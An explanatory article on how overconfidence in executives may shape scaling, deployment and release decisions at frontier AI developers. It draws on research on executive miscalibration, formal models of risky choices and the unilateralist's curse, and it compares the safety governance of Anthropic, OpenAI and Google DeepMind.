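# Executive overconfidence and safety decisions at frontier AI developers

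## Overconfidence and the decisions of an AI developer

Overconfidence is a belief in one's own ability, prospects or judgement that is stronger than the evidence supports. Psychologists study it mostly with quizzes and forecasts, and economists have used it to explain why some chief executives invest and buy other companies more boldly than others. It may also affect the executives of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. These executives decide whether to train a more capable model, use it inside the company and sell it, based on estimates of danger that nobody can check against a long record. Hardly anyone has measured their confidence directly. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of firm, and it is unclear how much of it applies to AI developers.

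### Three forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is expecting better results than one gets, as when a student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others, as when a student expects the best score in the class but half the class beats her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right. Researchers test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

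In terms of probability, a person's belief about her own score is a distribution over possible values. She overestimates if the distribution is centred too high, and she is overprecise if it is too narrow. She can therefore underestimate her score and still be overprecise.

An AI developer could overestimate how well a safeguard works or how much it covers. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an eleven-month gap in safeguards at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If Anthropic's executives believed throughout that the filters were on, they overestimated the protection in place, but if they knew the filters were off, they may instead have chosen to take the risk.

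Identifying overplacement requires a comparison with rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. In it, the company writes that it broadly expects "to lead the industry" in practices that reduce AI risk. That is overplacement only if the expectation is wrong. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on a similar belief. Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress to judge how far its models can speed up such research. If a rival were getting more out of comparable models, Google's estimate would be too low.

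The best evidence on overprecision concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for AI-driven research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In February 2026 the company judged that its models had not reached it. Most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy for the models, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic did not claim 99% confidence, which would have been overprecise on that evidence. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page the same month that a separate threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research, was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In August the company again found that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but said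 it was "less confident" in that answer than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR then examined the August assessment with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

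Yes-or-no thresholds make the forms of overconfidence hard to separate. Moore and Healy object to the most common design in their field, in which people choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and state how sure they are. Someone who is too sure of their answer shows both overestimation and overprecision, and no analysis can separate them. "Has this model crossed the threshold?" is the same type of question. A forecast of the month in which a model will cross the threshold, with a 90% range, would be much more informative about the forecaster.

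Moore and Healy give a simple account of why the forms can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a student expects a score of *m* before a quiz and afterward has a gut feeling that she scored *y*. Her sensible estimate is *w·m* + (1 − *w*)·*y*, where *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as her gut feeling gets less reliable. If she expected 5, but the quiz was unexpectedly hard and she scored 2, she might guess 3 for herself, which is too high. She knows even less about the other students, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 4, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. Hard tasks thus produce overestimation together with underplacement, and easy tasks do the reverse.

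Making a new kind of AI model safe is presumably a hard task. This account therefore implies that executives will overrate their safeguards but still suspect that their rivals' are better. Anthropic has said it expects to lead the industry, which doesn't fit that pattern. The company may in fact be ahead, or a theory of quiz scores may not apply here. Evidence of one form of overconfidence is not evidence of another. Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that when drivers rate themselves above average, their overplacement doesn't show that overestimation led some executive into a disastrous merger.

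### Four other reasons for a bold decision

Collins also remarks that people who tell stories of overconfidence and downfall have rarely assessed the confidence beforehand. This matters because a bold decision can have several causes, even if it ends badly. Suppose an executive releases a model now if *B* − *pH* > *W*, where *B* is the benefit of release, *p* the estimated probability of a serious harm, *H* its size and *W* the value of waiting. Overestimating the safeguards makes *p* too low. Overprecision also makes *W* too low, since an executive who is already sure of *p* expects little benefit from another month of tests. But an executive whose *p* is sound can make the same decision.

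An executive who approves a risky decision may have an appetite for risk rather than too much confidence. She may correctly estimate a 2% probability of harm and accept it. To distinguish her from an overconfident colleague, someone has to record both executives' estimates in advance and compare them with outcomes over many decisions. Only the risk-taker's estimates will match the outcomes, a property called calibration. AI developers seldom provide the estimates needed for this test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, grades dangers in its headings as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "low", and nobody can score these terms until the company attaches numbers to them.

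Financial incentives work through *B* and *H*, because the executive and the shareholders collect the benefit while other people suffer much of the harm. If pay or ownership changes while the safety evidence stays the same, and the decisions shift but the private forecasts don't, money was the cause. Money can also bend the forecasts, in which case both explanations are true. The timing of a decision proves little by itself. According to its *Announcements*, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November 2026 and started the roadshow for its share offering on 10 November, so a financial motive was certainly present. But three weeks later the company paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and a wish for quick revenue doesn't readily explain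 that pause.

Competitive pressure lowers *W*, because a company that waits may lose its place to a rival with weaker safeguards. How a developer acts when it is clearly ahead helps show whether this pressure is driving its decisions. Anthropic has committed to delaying development and deployment if it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that went ahead anyway could not blame its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic's reporting system also lets the company signal that it finds the industry's risk unacceptably high even while it decides to proceed. An executive who does that isn't underrating the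 danger, though she may be wrong about the competition.

Another possibility is deliberate overstatement, in which the executive announces a lower *p* than they privately believe. Only private records, such as internal memos, unredacted risk assessments and testimony under oath, can expose it. If the private estimates are as optimistic as the public ones and both turn out wrong, overconfidence is the better explanation. Researchers who study ordinary firms look for similar evidence in how chief executives handle their own stock options.

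Public statements usually mix these motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives several reasons for carrying on. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is a competitive reason, and he expects great benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By his own account, then, the decision depends on a belief, so it matters a great deal whether that belief is well calibrated. In support, he cites the company's track record and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both an overconfident founder and a well-calibrated one could write all of this sincerely.

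### The decisions and who makes them

Overconfidence can affect four kinds of decision at an AI developer. The developer decides whether to start, continue or pause training a more capable model (scaling), whether to use a model inside the company, often before releasing it or without releasing it (internal deployment), and whether to make a model available to outsiders (release). When something goes wrong, the developer also has to decide how serious it is, whether to restrict or withdraw the model, and whom to tell.

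At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states more directly that the group's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions". OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on publishing it that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

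At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and on any development or deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees set up to be independent of the shareholders. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the decision first.

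Outsiders can see less of how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes these decisions. Its framework leaves the decision to accept risk to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not identify. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) adds some detail. A Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a separate AGI Futures Council includes senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin and notes that much still depends on internal judgement.

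| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Development halts at "Critical" capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No named decision-maker. Further development requires adequate security for the model, but not the safeguards for deployment |
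| Internal deployment | Leadership, with the same advice. Large-scale use of a model with "High" cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The governance function, for high-risk uses of models that reach research or misalignment thresholds |
| Release | Leadership, with the same advice and board oversight | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and Trust learn of it afterwards, except in the case above | Launch Review forum |
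| Incident | Response teams investigate and contain it under a written plan | Company investigates reported breaches of the policy. The board hears promptly of confirmed ones that pose a material safety risk | The governance function reviews material changes to a model's safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind (2025) at first reviewed safety cases only before external launches, then began to extend these reviews to large internal deployments. Developers' rules are generally stricter near release than at the start of training. The rules for training mostly cover when work must stop, and management decides whether to launch an ordinary run. Anthropic may soon add rules on the pace of development itself. It announced plans for such a policy in October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans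 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the final say on most of these decisions, while directors mainly oversee them or are told about them. An executive's misjudgement can directly determine a decision unless a subordinate changes her mind.

### Why experience corrects so little

Moore and Healy distinguish three stages after a student takes a quiz. She first has only a gut feeling about how she did, then learns her own score, and then learns everyone else's. AI executives judging catastrophic risk remain almost permanently at the first stage, whereas a weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained.

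One reason overconfidence can go uncorrected is that the harms are rare. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and notes that some of the harms it guards against "have never been realized". Suppose each release carries a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster, but the executive believes the chance is 1 in 1,000. Ten releases will pass without disaster about 90% of the time at the true risk, compared with about 99% if the executive were right. An executive who underestimates the risk tenfold will therefore probably still have a clean record. This is a problem for any developer that counts a clean record in its favour. Google lists the historical incidence of related events among the factors that bear on how strong its safeguards must be, which is reasonable for frequent, minor misuse but provides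 very little information about the risk of catastrophe.

The other difficulty is that problems can take a long time to appear. Someone may misuse a model long after its release, and a flaw introduced during training may not show until the model is in wide use. The filters at Anthropic were off for eleven months, even though the problem was in the company's own systems.

Much of the damage would also fall on people who had no part in the decision. No developer could cover hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, let alone compensate for thousands of deaths, so the company's accounts would show only part of the harm. Because several developers sell similar models, it might also be unclear whose model was responsible. Executives could learn sooner from smaller incidents and near misses, which are more frequent, if someone records them and compares them with the company's predictions.

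## Theory of overconfident leaders

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, Goel and Thakor (2008) use an economic model to argue that even a board that cares only about the firm's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one.

### Why promotion favours overconfident managers

The managers in the model compete to replace a retiring chief executive. Some are overconfident, some judge risks correctly, and some are diffident, meaning they trust their own judgement too little. The board wants the most able manager but has to infer ability from results. An overconfident manager underestimates the risk of her projects, so she takes on more risk than she realises. Risky projects produce more extreme results, both good and bad, and the manager with the best result gets the job.

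Underestimating risk can help a manager a lot when there are many candidates. Suppose ten equally able managers have the same average results. The results of nine have a standard deviation of 1, while the tenth underestimates risk and her results have a standard deviation of 2. If the results are normally distributed, she comes first about 24% of the time instead of 10%. She comes last equally often, but that is no worse for her than coming second. She would have no advantage against a single rival.

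A board that could see how much risk each manager had taken would give less credit to a manager who succeeded by luck. But the risk of a rare disaster is hard to judge from a manager's record, because even reckless managers usually have clean ones.

There is some evidence for this kind of selection. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, which tested the theory, found disproportionately many overconfident chief executives both working and retiring in innovative industries. But promotion contests may not be the reason. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) notes that managers also self-select, and that overconfident ones tend to end up at fast-growing firms with a lot of debt. Ding's (2023) thesis on chief executives who leave a company found that the overconfident ones were more likely to get the top job at another firm and spent less time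 looking for it. They were also more likely to improve the new firm's performance, so the boards may have had good reason to hire them.

### How much overconfidence helps a firm

Goel and Thakor offer a reason why a sensible board might want an overconfident chief executive. Shareholders can spread their money over many firms, while a chief executive's wealth and reputation depend on one. If she is risk-averse, she will turn down some risky projects that would benefit the shareholders. A little overconfidence offsets her caution and raises the firm's value, but too much leads her to accept bad projects, and the value falls again.

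For example, suppose projects of a certain kind lose $4 million on average, but the chief executive's own analysis of one project predicts a gain of $6 million. If the analysis and the average deserve equal weight, the project is worth $1 million. She requires an expected gain of at least $2 million to take the risk, so she rejects it and the shareholders lose out. If she gave her own analysis a weight of 65%, she would value the project at $2.5 million and accept it. Suppose her analysis of a second project predicts a gain of only $3 million, which makes its true value minus $0.5 million. At a weight of 65% she still rejects it, but at 90% she values it at $2.3 million and accepts it.

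Goel and Thakor point out that a greater appetite for risk would have a different effect from overconfidence. An executive who weighed the evidence correctly and was willing to accept any positive expected gain would take the first project but reject the second, because her appetite for risk would not make her mistake a losing project for a good one.

In the model, overconfident chief executives also gather too little information, and the same example shows why. An executive who correctly gives her analysis a weight of 50% knows that 50% of the original variance in the project's value remains. One who gives it 90% thinks that only 10% remains, so another study seems hardly worth paying for.

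In the model, the board eventually fires chief executives who are far too diffident or far too confident. But it aims for the level of confidence that is best for shareholders, which may not be best for anyone else. Suppose the first project also imposed an expected cost of $3 million on outsiders. The cautious executive who turned it down unintentionally protected them, while the slightly overconfident one, whom shareholders would prefer, would harm them by accepting it. Since outsiders would bear much of the damage from an AI disaster, a well-run board could choose a chief executive who is too confident from the public's point of view.

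### Overconfidence and investment

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, take the chief executive as given and ask how much she will invest. They deliberately leave out selfishness and secrecy. Their executive tries to maximise the value of current shareholders' stake, and her only fault is that she overestimates the return on new investment by some percentage Δ.

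A rational executive keeps investing until the last dollar returns one dollar. An executive who overestimates returns by a fraction Δ continues until the last dollar returns 1/(1 + Δ), because she expects it to return a full dollar. Suppose an investment of *I* million dollars returns 20√*I* million. The best investment is $100 million, which returns $200 million for a gain of $100 million. An executive who overestimates returns by 20% invests $144 million and gains $96 million. If she overestimates them by 50%, she invests $225 million and gains $75 million. In ordinary investment, the loss from overconfidence therefore grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose little money.

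Overconfidence also affects how she pays for the project. If she thinks a share is worth $120 but the market will pay only $100, selling a new share seems to her to give away $20. She therefore uses the firm's cash first, then safe debt, and sells shares last. This leads to the testable prediction that an overconfident executive's investment should rise and fall with her firm's cash, while a rational executive's should not.

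In the 2004 model, an overconfident CEO overinvests even when cash is short, though by less than she would like. In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate later added the assumption that she also overestimates the company's existing assets. If she overrates those assets more than the new project, selling shares looks so expensive to her that she may invest too little. The link between cash and investment holds in both versions. In company records from 1997 to 2012, it appears among firms with low-rated or unrated debt but not among those with investment-grade debt. *Self-serving attribution and managerial investment decision* argues that explanations based on managerial optimism use an incomplete analysis that doesn't fit the mechanism they propose.

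Applied to AI developers, the model suggests that sceptical investors restrain an overconfident executive, because she dislikes selling shares at the price they offer. The restraint disappears if the investors are as optimistic as she is. Anthropic has raised money by selling new shares to private investors in successive funding rounds, which is some evidence that its executives did not think these investors were badly undervaluing the company. The executives and investors could still both have been too optimistic. The model also concerns only expected profits, and an executive who judges revenue correctly could still misjudge safeguards.

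Malmendier and Tate observe that share-based pay and better disclosure, the usual remedies for bad investment, may not help with an executive who already believes she is acting in the shareholders' interest. They suggest a more active board or limits on how she may use the firm's cash. By the same reasoning, making an AI executive liable for a disaster would do little to make her more careful if she is certain it won't happen.

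### Founders

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both co-founded their companies, so neither won the job in the kind of contest Goel and Thakor describe. Founders select themselves, and if several people have the same idea for a business, the one who rates its chances highest is the most likely to start it.

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two-thirds of them by starting the firm. Asked for the odds that their business would succeed, the owners gave an average answer of 8.1 out of 10; 81% said at least 7, and a third said 10. For "any business like yours", the average was only 5.9. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

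Advantages that earlier research had linked to success, such as relevant experience and more starting capital, explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. Owners with these advantages should have been more hopeful than the others. Confidence also did not differ between people who had just started and those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

The survey is limited evidence of overconfidence. It did not define success or track which firms survived, and an owner who sells her business at a profit has not failed. The owners also answered after committing their money, and people tend to exaggerate the merits of choices they have made. Cooper and colleagues think this explains much of the optimism. If so, founding a company may make people overconfident as well as attract those who already are. An AI executive who has spent heavily on training a model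 might overrate its safety for the same reason.

An experiment can separate confidence in one's skill from a liking for risk. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had players decide whether to enter a market where earnings depended on rank. Rank was determined by chance in some rounds and by skill in others. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants together made an average profit of $16.87 per round when rank was random and lost $1.56 when it depended on skill, because more people entered the skill rounds. A liking for risk would have drawn people into both kinds of round. The players apparently forgot that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled.

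This probably doesn't apply to frontier AI. Collins describes a later experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered a market when it looked easy and too few when it looked difficult. Building a frontier model is difficult, so the average person would underrate her chances. The few who try anyway may be unusually confident, unusually able or both, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

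Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, found that founders running large American companies were more overconfident than hired chief executives on four measures, including the tone of their tweets and how they handled their stock options. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports from a survey of Chinese chief executives that founders took more risk, and attributes this to overconfidence. The difference was smaller among younger chief executives and among those who chaired the board. The second result is surprising if a separate chair is supposed to restrain a founder. Fahlenbrach (2009), however, found that firms still run by their founders invested more in research and had strong stock returns that he could not easily explain. Founders' confidence may therefore have benefited shareholders, but stock returns would not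 reveal a small risk of a very large harm to other people.

### One executive's release decision

Deciding whether to release a dangerous model differs from choosing the size of an investment because the likely outcome is a moderate gain and the unlikely one is an enormous loss. Suppose a release gains 1 if all goes well and loses 100 if it causes serious harm. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected value of release is (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/101, about 0.99%.

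Two hypothetical executives, Ruth and Maya, both think the chance of harm is 0.5%. Ruth is as sure of this as if she had seen 5 harms in 1,000 past trials. Maya is only as sure as if she had seen 0.5 harms in 100 trials. The company then runs 200 new trials under realistic conditions and finds 3 harms. Each executive adds these results to her earlier counts and divides total harms by total trials. Ruth's estimate is now 8/1,200, or 0.67%, and Maya's is 3.5/300, or 1.17%. Ruth releases the model and Maya doesn't.

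| Harms in 200 new trials | Ruth's estimate | Maya's estimate | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42% | 0.17% | Both |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.17% | Ruth |
| 7 | 1.00% | 2.50% | Neither |

Ruth and Maya value the gain and the harm in the same way and began with the same estimate, so neither greed nor optimism can explain their disagreement. Whether Ruth is overconfident depends on where her certainty came from. If she has evidence equivalent to 1,000 comparable trials, she is right to discount 3 harms as partly bad luck. If she has only as much evidence as Maya, she is overprecise and lets through a model she ought to hold back. It is difficult to judge whether trials of older models count as comparable. An executive who counts every uneventful month with a weaker model as evidence about a much stronger one could quickly come to believe they have 1,000 trials' worth of evidence.

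Overprecision can also delay release. After 200 trials without harm, Maya is the more relaxed of the two, because she learns more from both good and bad news. An executive who was too sure that a model was dangerous would hold it back for too long.

Ruth also has less reason to run the trials. She would need to see 7 harms to change her mind, and she puts the chance of seeing that many below 1 in 1,000. Maya would need to see only 3, and she puts the chance of that at about 13%. If the trials delay the release by a month, Ruth will regard them as a waste of time. Goel and Thakor predict this same neglect of information, which means that an overprecise executive may never see the evidence that would correct her.

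The size of the harm can matter more than any of this. If harm costs 1,000 times the gain, the limit falls to about 0.1%, and neither executive should release, even before the trials. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the original harm, the limit rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and both release in every case in the table. Overprecision changes the decision only when the estimates are close to the limit.

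### Several developers with the same choice

A harmful release becomes more likely when several developers can make the same mistake. Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all five withhold their models is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 67%.

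Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins and pays too much. Everyone in their model wants the best for the world, and nobody's estimate is biased. The problem arises because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released some European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

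The worse a project is, the less likely people are to misjudge it. In the standard version of the model, errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so a project with a true value of about −0.84 looks worthwhile to 20% of people. At a true value of −2, only 2.3% would misjudge it, and the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead falls to 11%. The curse is therefore strongest for AI models that are harmful but not obviously so.

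AI developers probably do not judge independently, because they use similar training methods and many of the same tests. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance of a release would be 20%, the same as for one developer. If they reached the same judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 44%. Shared evidence therefore weakens the curse, but developers can also share a bias. If the industry's leaders are overconfident for the reasons above, each one's chance of error might be 40% instead of 20%. If their errors were otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of the five would release would be 92%.

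Equal access to the model is also a poor assumption. Only the company that holds a model can release it, unless somebody steals it or the company publishes it for anyone to run. While one developer has a clear lead, only that developer can make the mistake, and the risk is 20%. It rises to 36% when a second developer builds an equivalent model and to 49% with a third. The 67% figure therefore assumes five developers with equivalent models. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the result is the same whoever acts, but one developer may have much better safeguards than another. A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, which makes the problem milder if it notices the harm in time.

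Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Each could require a better expected result before going ahead. In an example where the true values of projects also have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimate of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, instead of zero. They could also vote. If five developers with independent 20% error rates followed the majority, they would release the harmful model only about 6% of the time. If they all made the same errors, though, a vote would leave the risk at 20%. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until they met at Asilomar in February 1975.

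*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who act alone, and quotes the original paper's admission that its principle might not have made the past better. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. This does not settle whether the AI industry today has too much deference or too little, though the competition between developers suggests too little.

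Who gets to vote also matters. A vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and therefore never acquired the means to carry it out. In AI, that would exclude researchers and companies that chose not to build frontier models because they considered them too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues mention giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, but they don't settle who should vote.

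## Surveys and forecast records

Goel and Thakor's model predicts that companies tend to promote people who are too sure of their own estimates. Researchers can test whether senior executives are overconfident in this way by surveying them for forecasts with ranges, then comparing their answers with what happens.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The largest body of evidence comes from chief financial officers. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 of their forecasts in 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. Each respondent forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 stock index. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If their estimates had been well calibrated, the return would have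 landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

The finance chiefs' average range for one-year market returns ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Any finance chief could have looked this up, but only 3.4% gave a range wider than 42.2 points. Returns fell below the stated range 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time, so general optimism about the market can't explain the errors.

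The 13,300 forecasts concern only 40 outcomes, because everyone who answered the same survey was forecasting the same return. These outcomes also overlap, since each covers a full year. A single crash can also make everyone wrong at once. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that included the following year's return of −47%. But bad luck can't account for the whole gap. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the 36% figure at only 7.8 points. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, the return fell inside the range just 59% of the time.

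Ben-David and colleagues also tested whether finance chiefs are simply bad at estimating. They asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20, and those who did badly were not noticeably more overprecise than the rest. A more serious worry is that usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited to each survey answered. The researchers found no sign that overprecise people were more likely to respond, and a separate survey of Japanese executives found almost exactly the same success rate.

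### The same people's companies

Errors about the stock market matter more if executives make similar errors about their own companies. In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues asked finance chiefs for a similar range for the return on their companies' new investments. The 331 usable answers implied an average standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Returns on invested capital among listed companies had a standard deviation of 36.5 points in the years up to 2007. Finance chiefs know more about their own projects than outsiders do, but that is unlikely to justify ranges about seven times narrower. Those who were most overprecise about the market also tended to be the most overprecise about their own projects.

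Companies with overprecise finance chiefs invested and borrowed slightly more. If a finance chief was one standard deviation more overprecise than average about ten-year market returns, the company's yearly investment was higher by 0.6% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7%. Overprecision about one-year returns went with extra debt worth 1.3% of assets, compared with an average of 22.5%. The links between one-year overprecision and investment, and between ten-year overprecision and debt, were too weak to distinguish from chance. Investment also rose by about 0.7 percentage points after a finance chief who was overprecise about ten-year returns took office, which suggests that the finance chief had some influence. The researchers don't claim to have proved this, since a company that plans to expand may look for a bold finance chief.

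Nobody has tested whether AI executives who are overconfident about revenue are also overconfident about safeguards. The finance chiefs made forecasts about financial returns in both cases, and those two cases are much more alike than revenue and safety. They were also not chief executives, who have the final say on most safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What finance chiefs learn from their mistakes

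Boutros and colleagues extended the surveys to 2017 and followed the people who answered more than once. The average forecast return was 5.0%, the same as the average actual return. But from late 2011 onward, respondents' ranges included the actual return only 24% of the time, even less often than before.

When the return fell outside someone's range, their next range was usually wider, but not by much. Ranges averaged 12.3 points wide before a miss and grew by 2.0 points afterward. The middle 80% of historical returns in this study spans 40.6 points, so the new ranges were still about 26 points too narrow. At 2.0 points per miss, a finance chief would need about 14 misses in a row to reach the right width. In practice, people adjust less each time. Ranges grew by 3.0 points after a person's first miss and had stopped growing by the ninth. They also shrank by 5.6 points after a success.

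The people with the narrowest ranges widened them least after a miss. Those who started with ranges of less than 10 points widened them by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while those who started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4 points.

Boutros and colleagues show that this could happen even if people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, provided they start out too certain. Suppose a finance chief believes that returns have a variance of *v* and is as sure of this as if she had seen *N* years of data. If the next return differs from the mean by *d*, her new estimate of the variance is (*Nv* + *d*²)/(*N* + 1). If she thinks the standard deviation is 5.5 points and the return then differs from the mean by 20 points, she raises her estimate of the standard deviation to 8.0 when *N* is 10, but only to 6.1 when *N* is 50. Her range widens by 45% in the first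 case and 11% in the second. Ruth, the more certain of the two hypothetical executives deciding on a release, held on to her estimate for the same reason. Each further year of data also adds to *N*, which would explain why experienced respondents adjust less.

One finance chief answered 44 times, more than anyone else. This person's first range was 5 points wide. The running average width rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

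The finance chiefs had good conditions for learning because they could check each forecast against the actual return a year later. Weather forecasters, whom Boutros and colleagues cite as well calibrated, have even better conditions. AI executives judging catastrophic risk have far worse ones, so experience will probably reduce their overconfidence even less than it reduced the finance chiefs'. Deliberate training in calibration might help more.

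### How to score calibration

The simplest score, which Ben-David and colleagues used, is the share of outcomes that fall within the stated range. Someone who knows nothing can easily score 80% by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time.

The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing the outcome. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. A lower score is better, so a narrow range does well overall only if it usually contains the outcome. If the market falls by 20%, the finance chiefs' average range scores 14.5 + 10 × 17.3 = 187.5, while the historical range scores 42.2 + 10 × 6.6 = 108.2. If the market rises by 5%, neither range is penalized and the finance chiefs' range scores better, with 14.5 against 42.2.

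A forecaster who gives probabilities for yes-or-no events is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero. Suppose an executive makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. Her score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% every time. If she had said 70%, she would have scored 0.21.

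Ten forecasts don't prove much, however. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. Calibration is also different from knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge, so a bad score can mean ignorance as well as overconfidence.

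### Public forecasts by AI executives

An AI executive's forecasting record can be scored properly only if it includes many forecasts that each name an event, a date and a probability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all made dated predictions but seldom attach probabilities.

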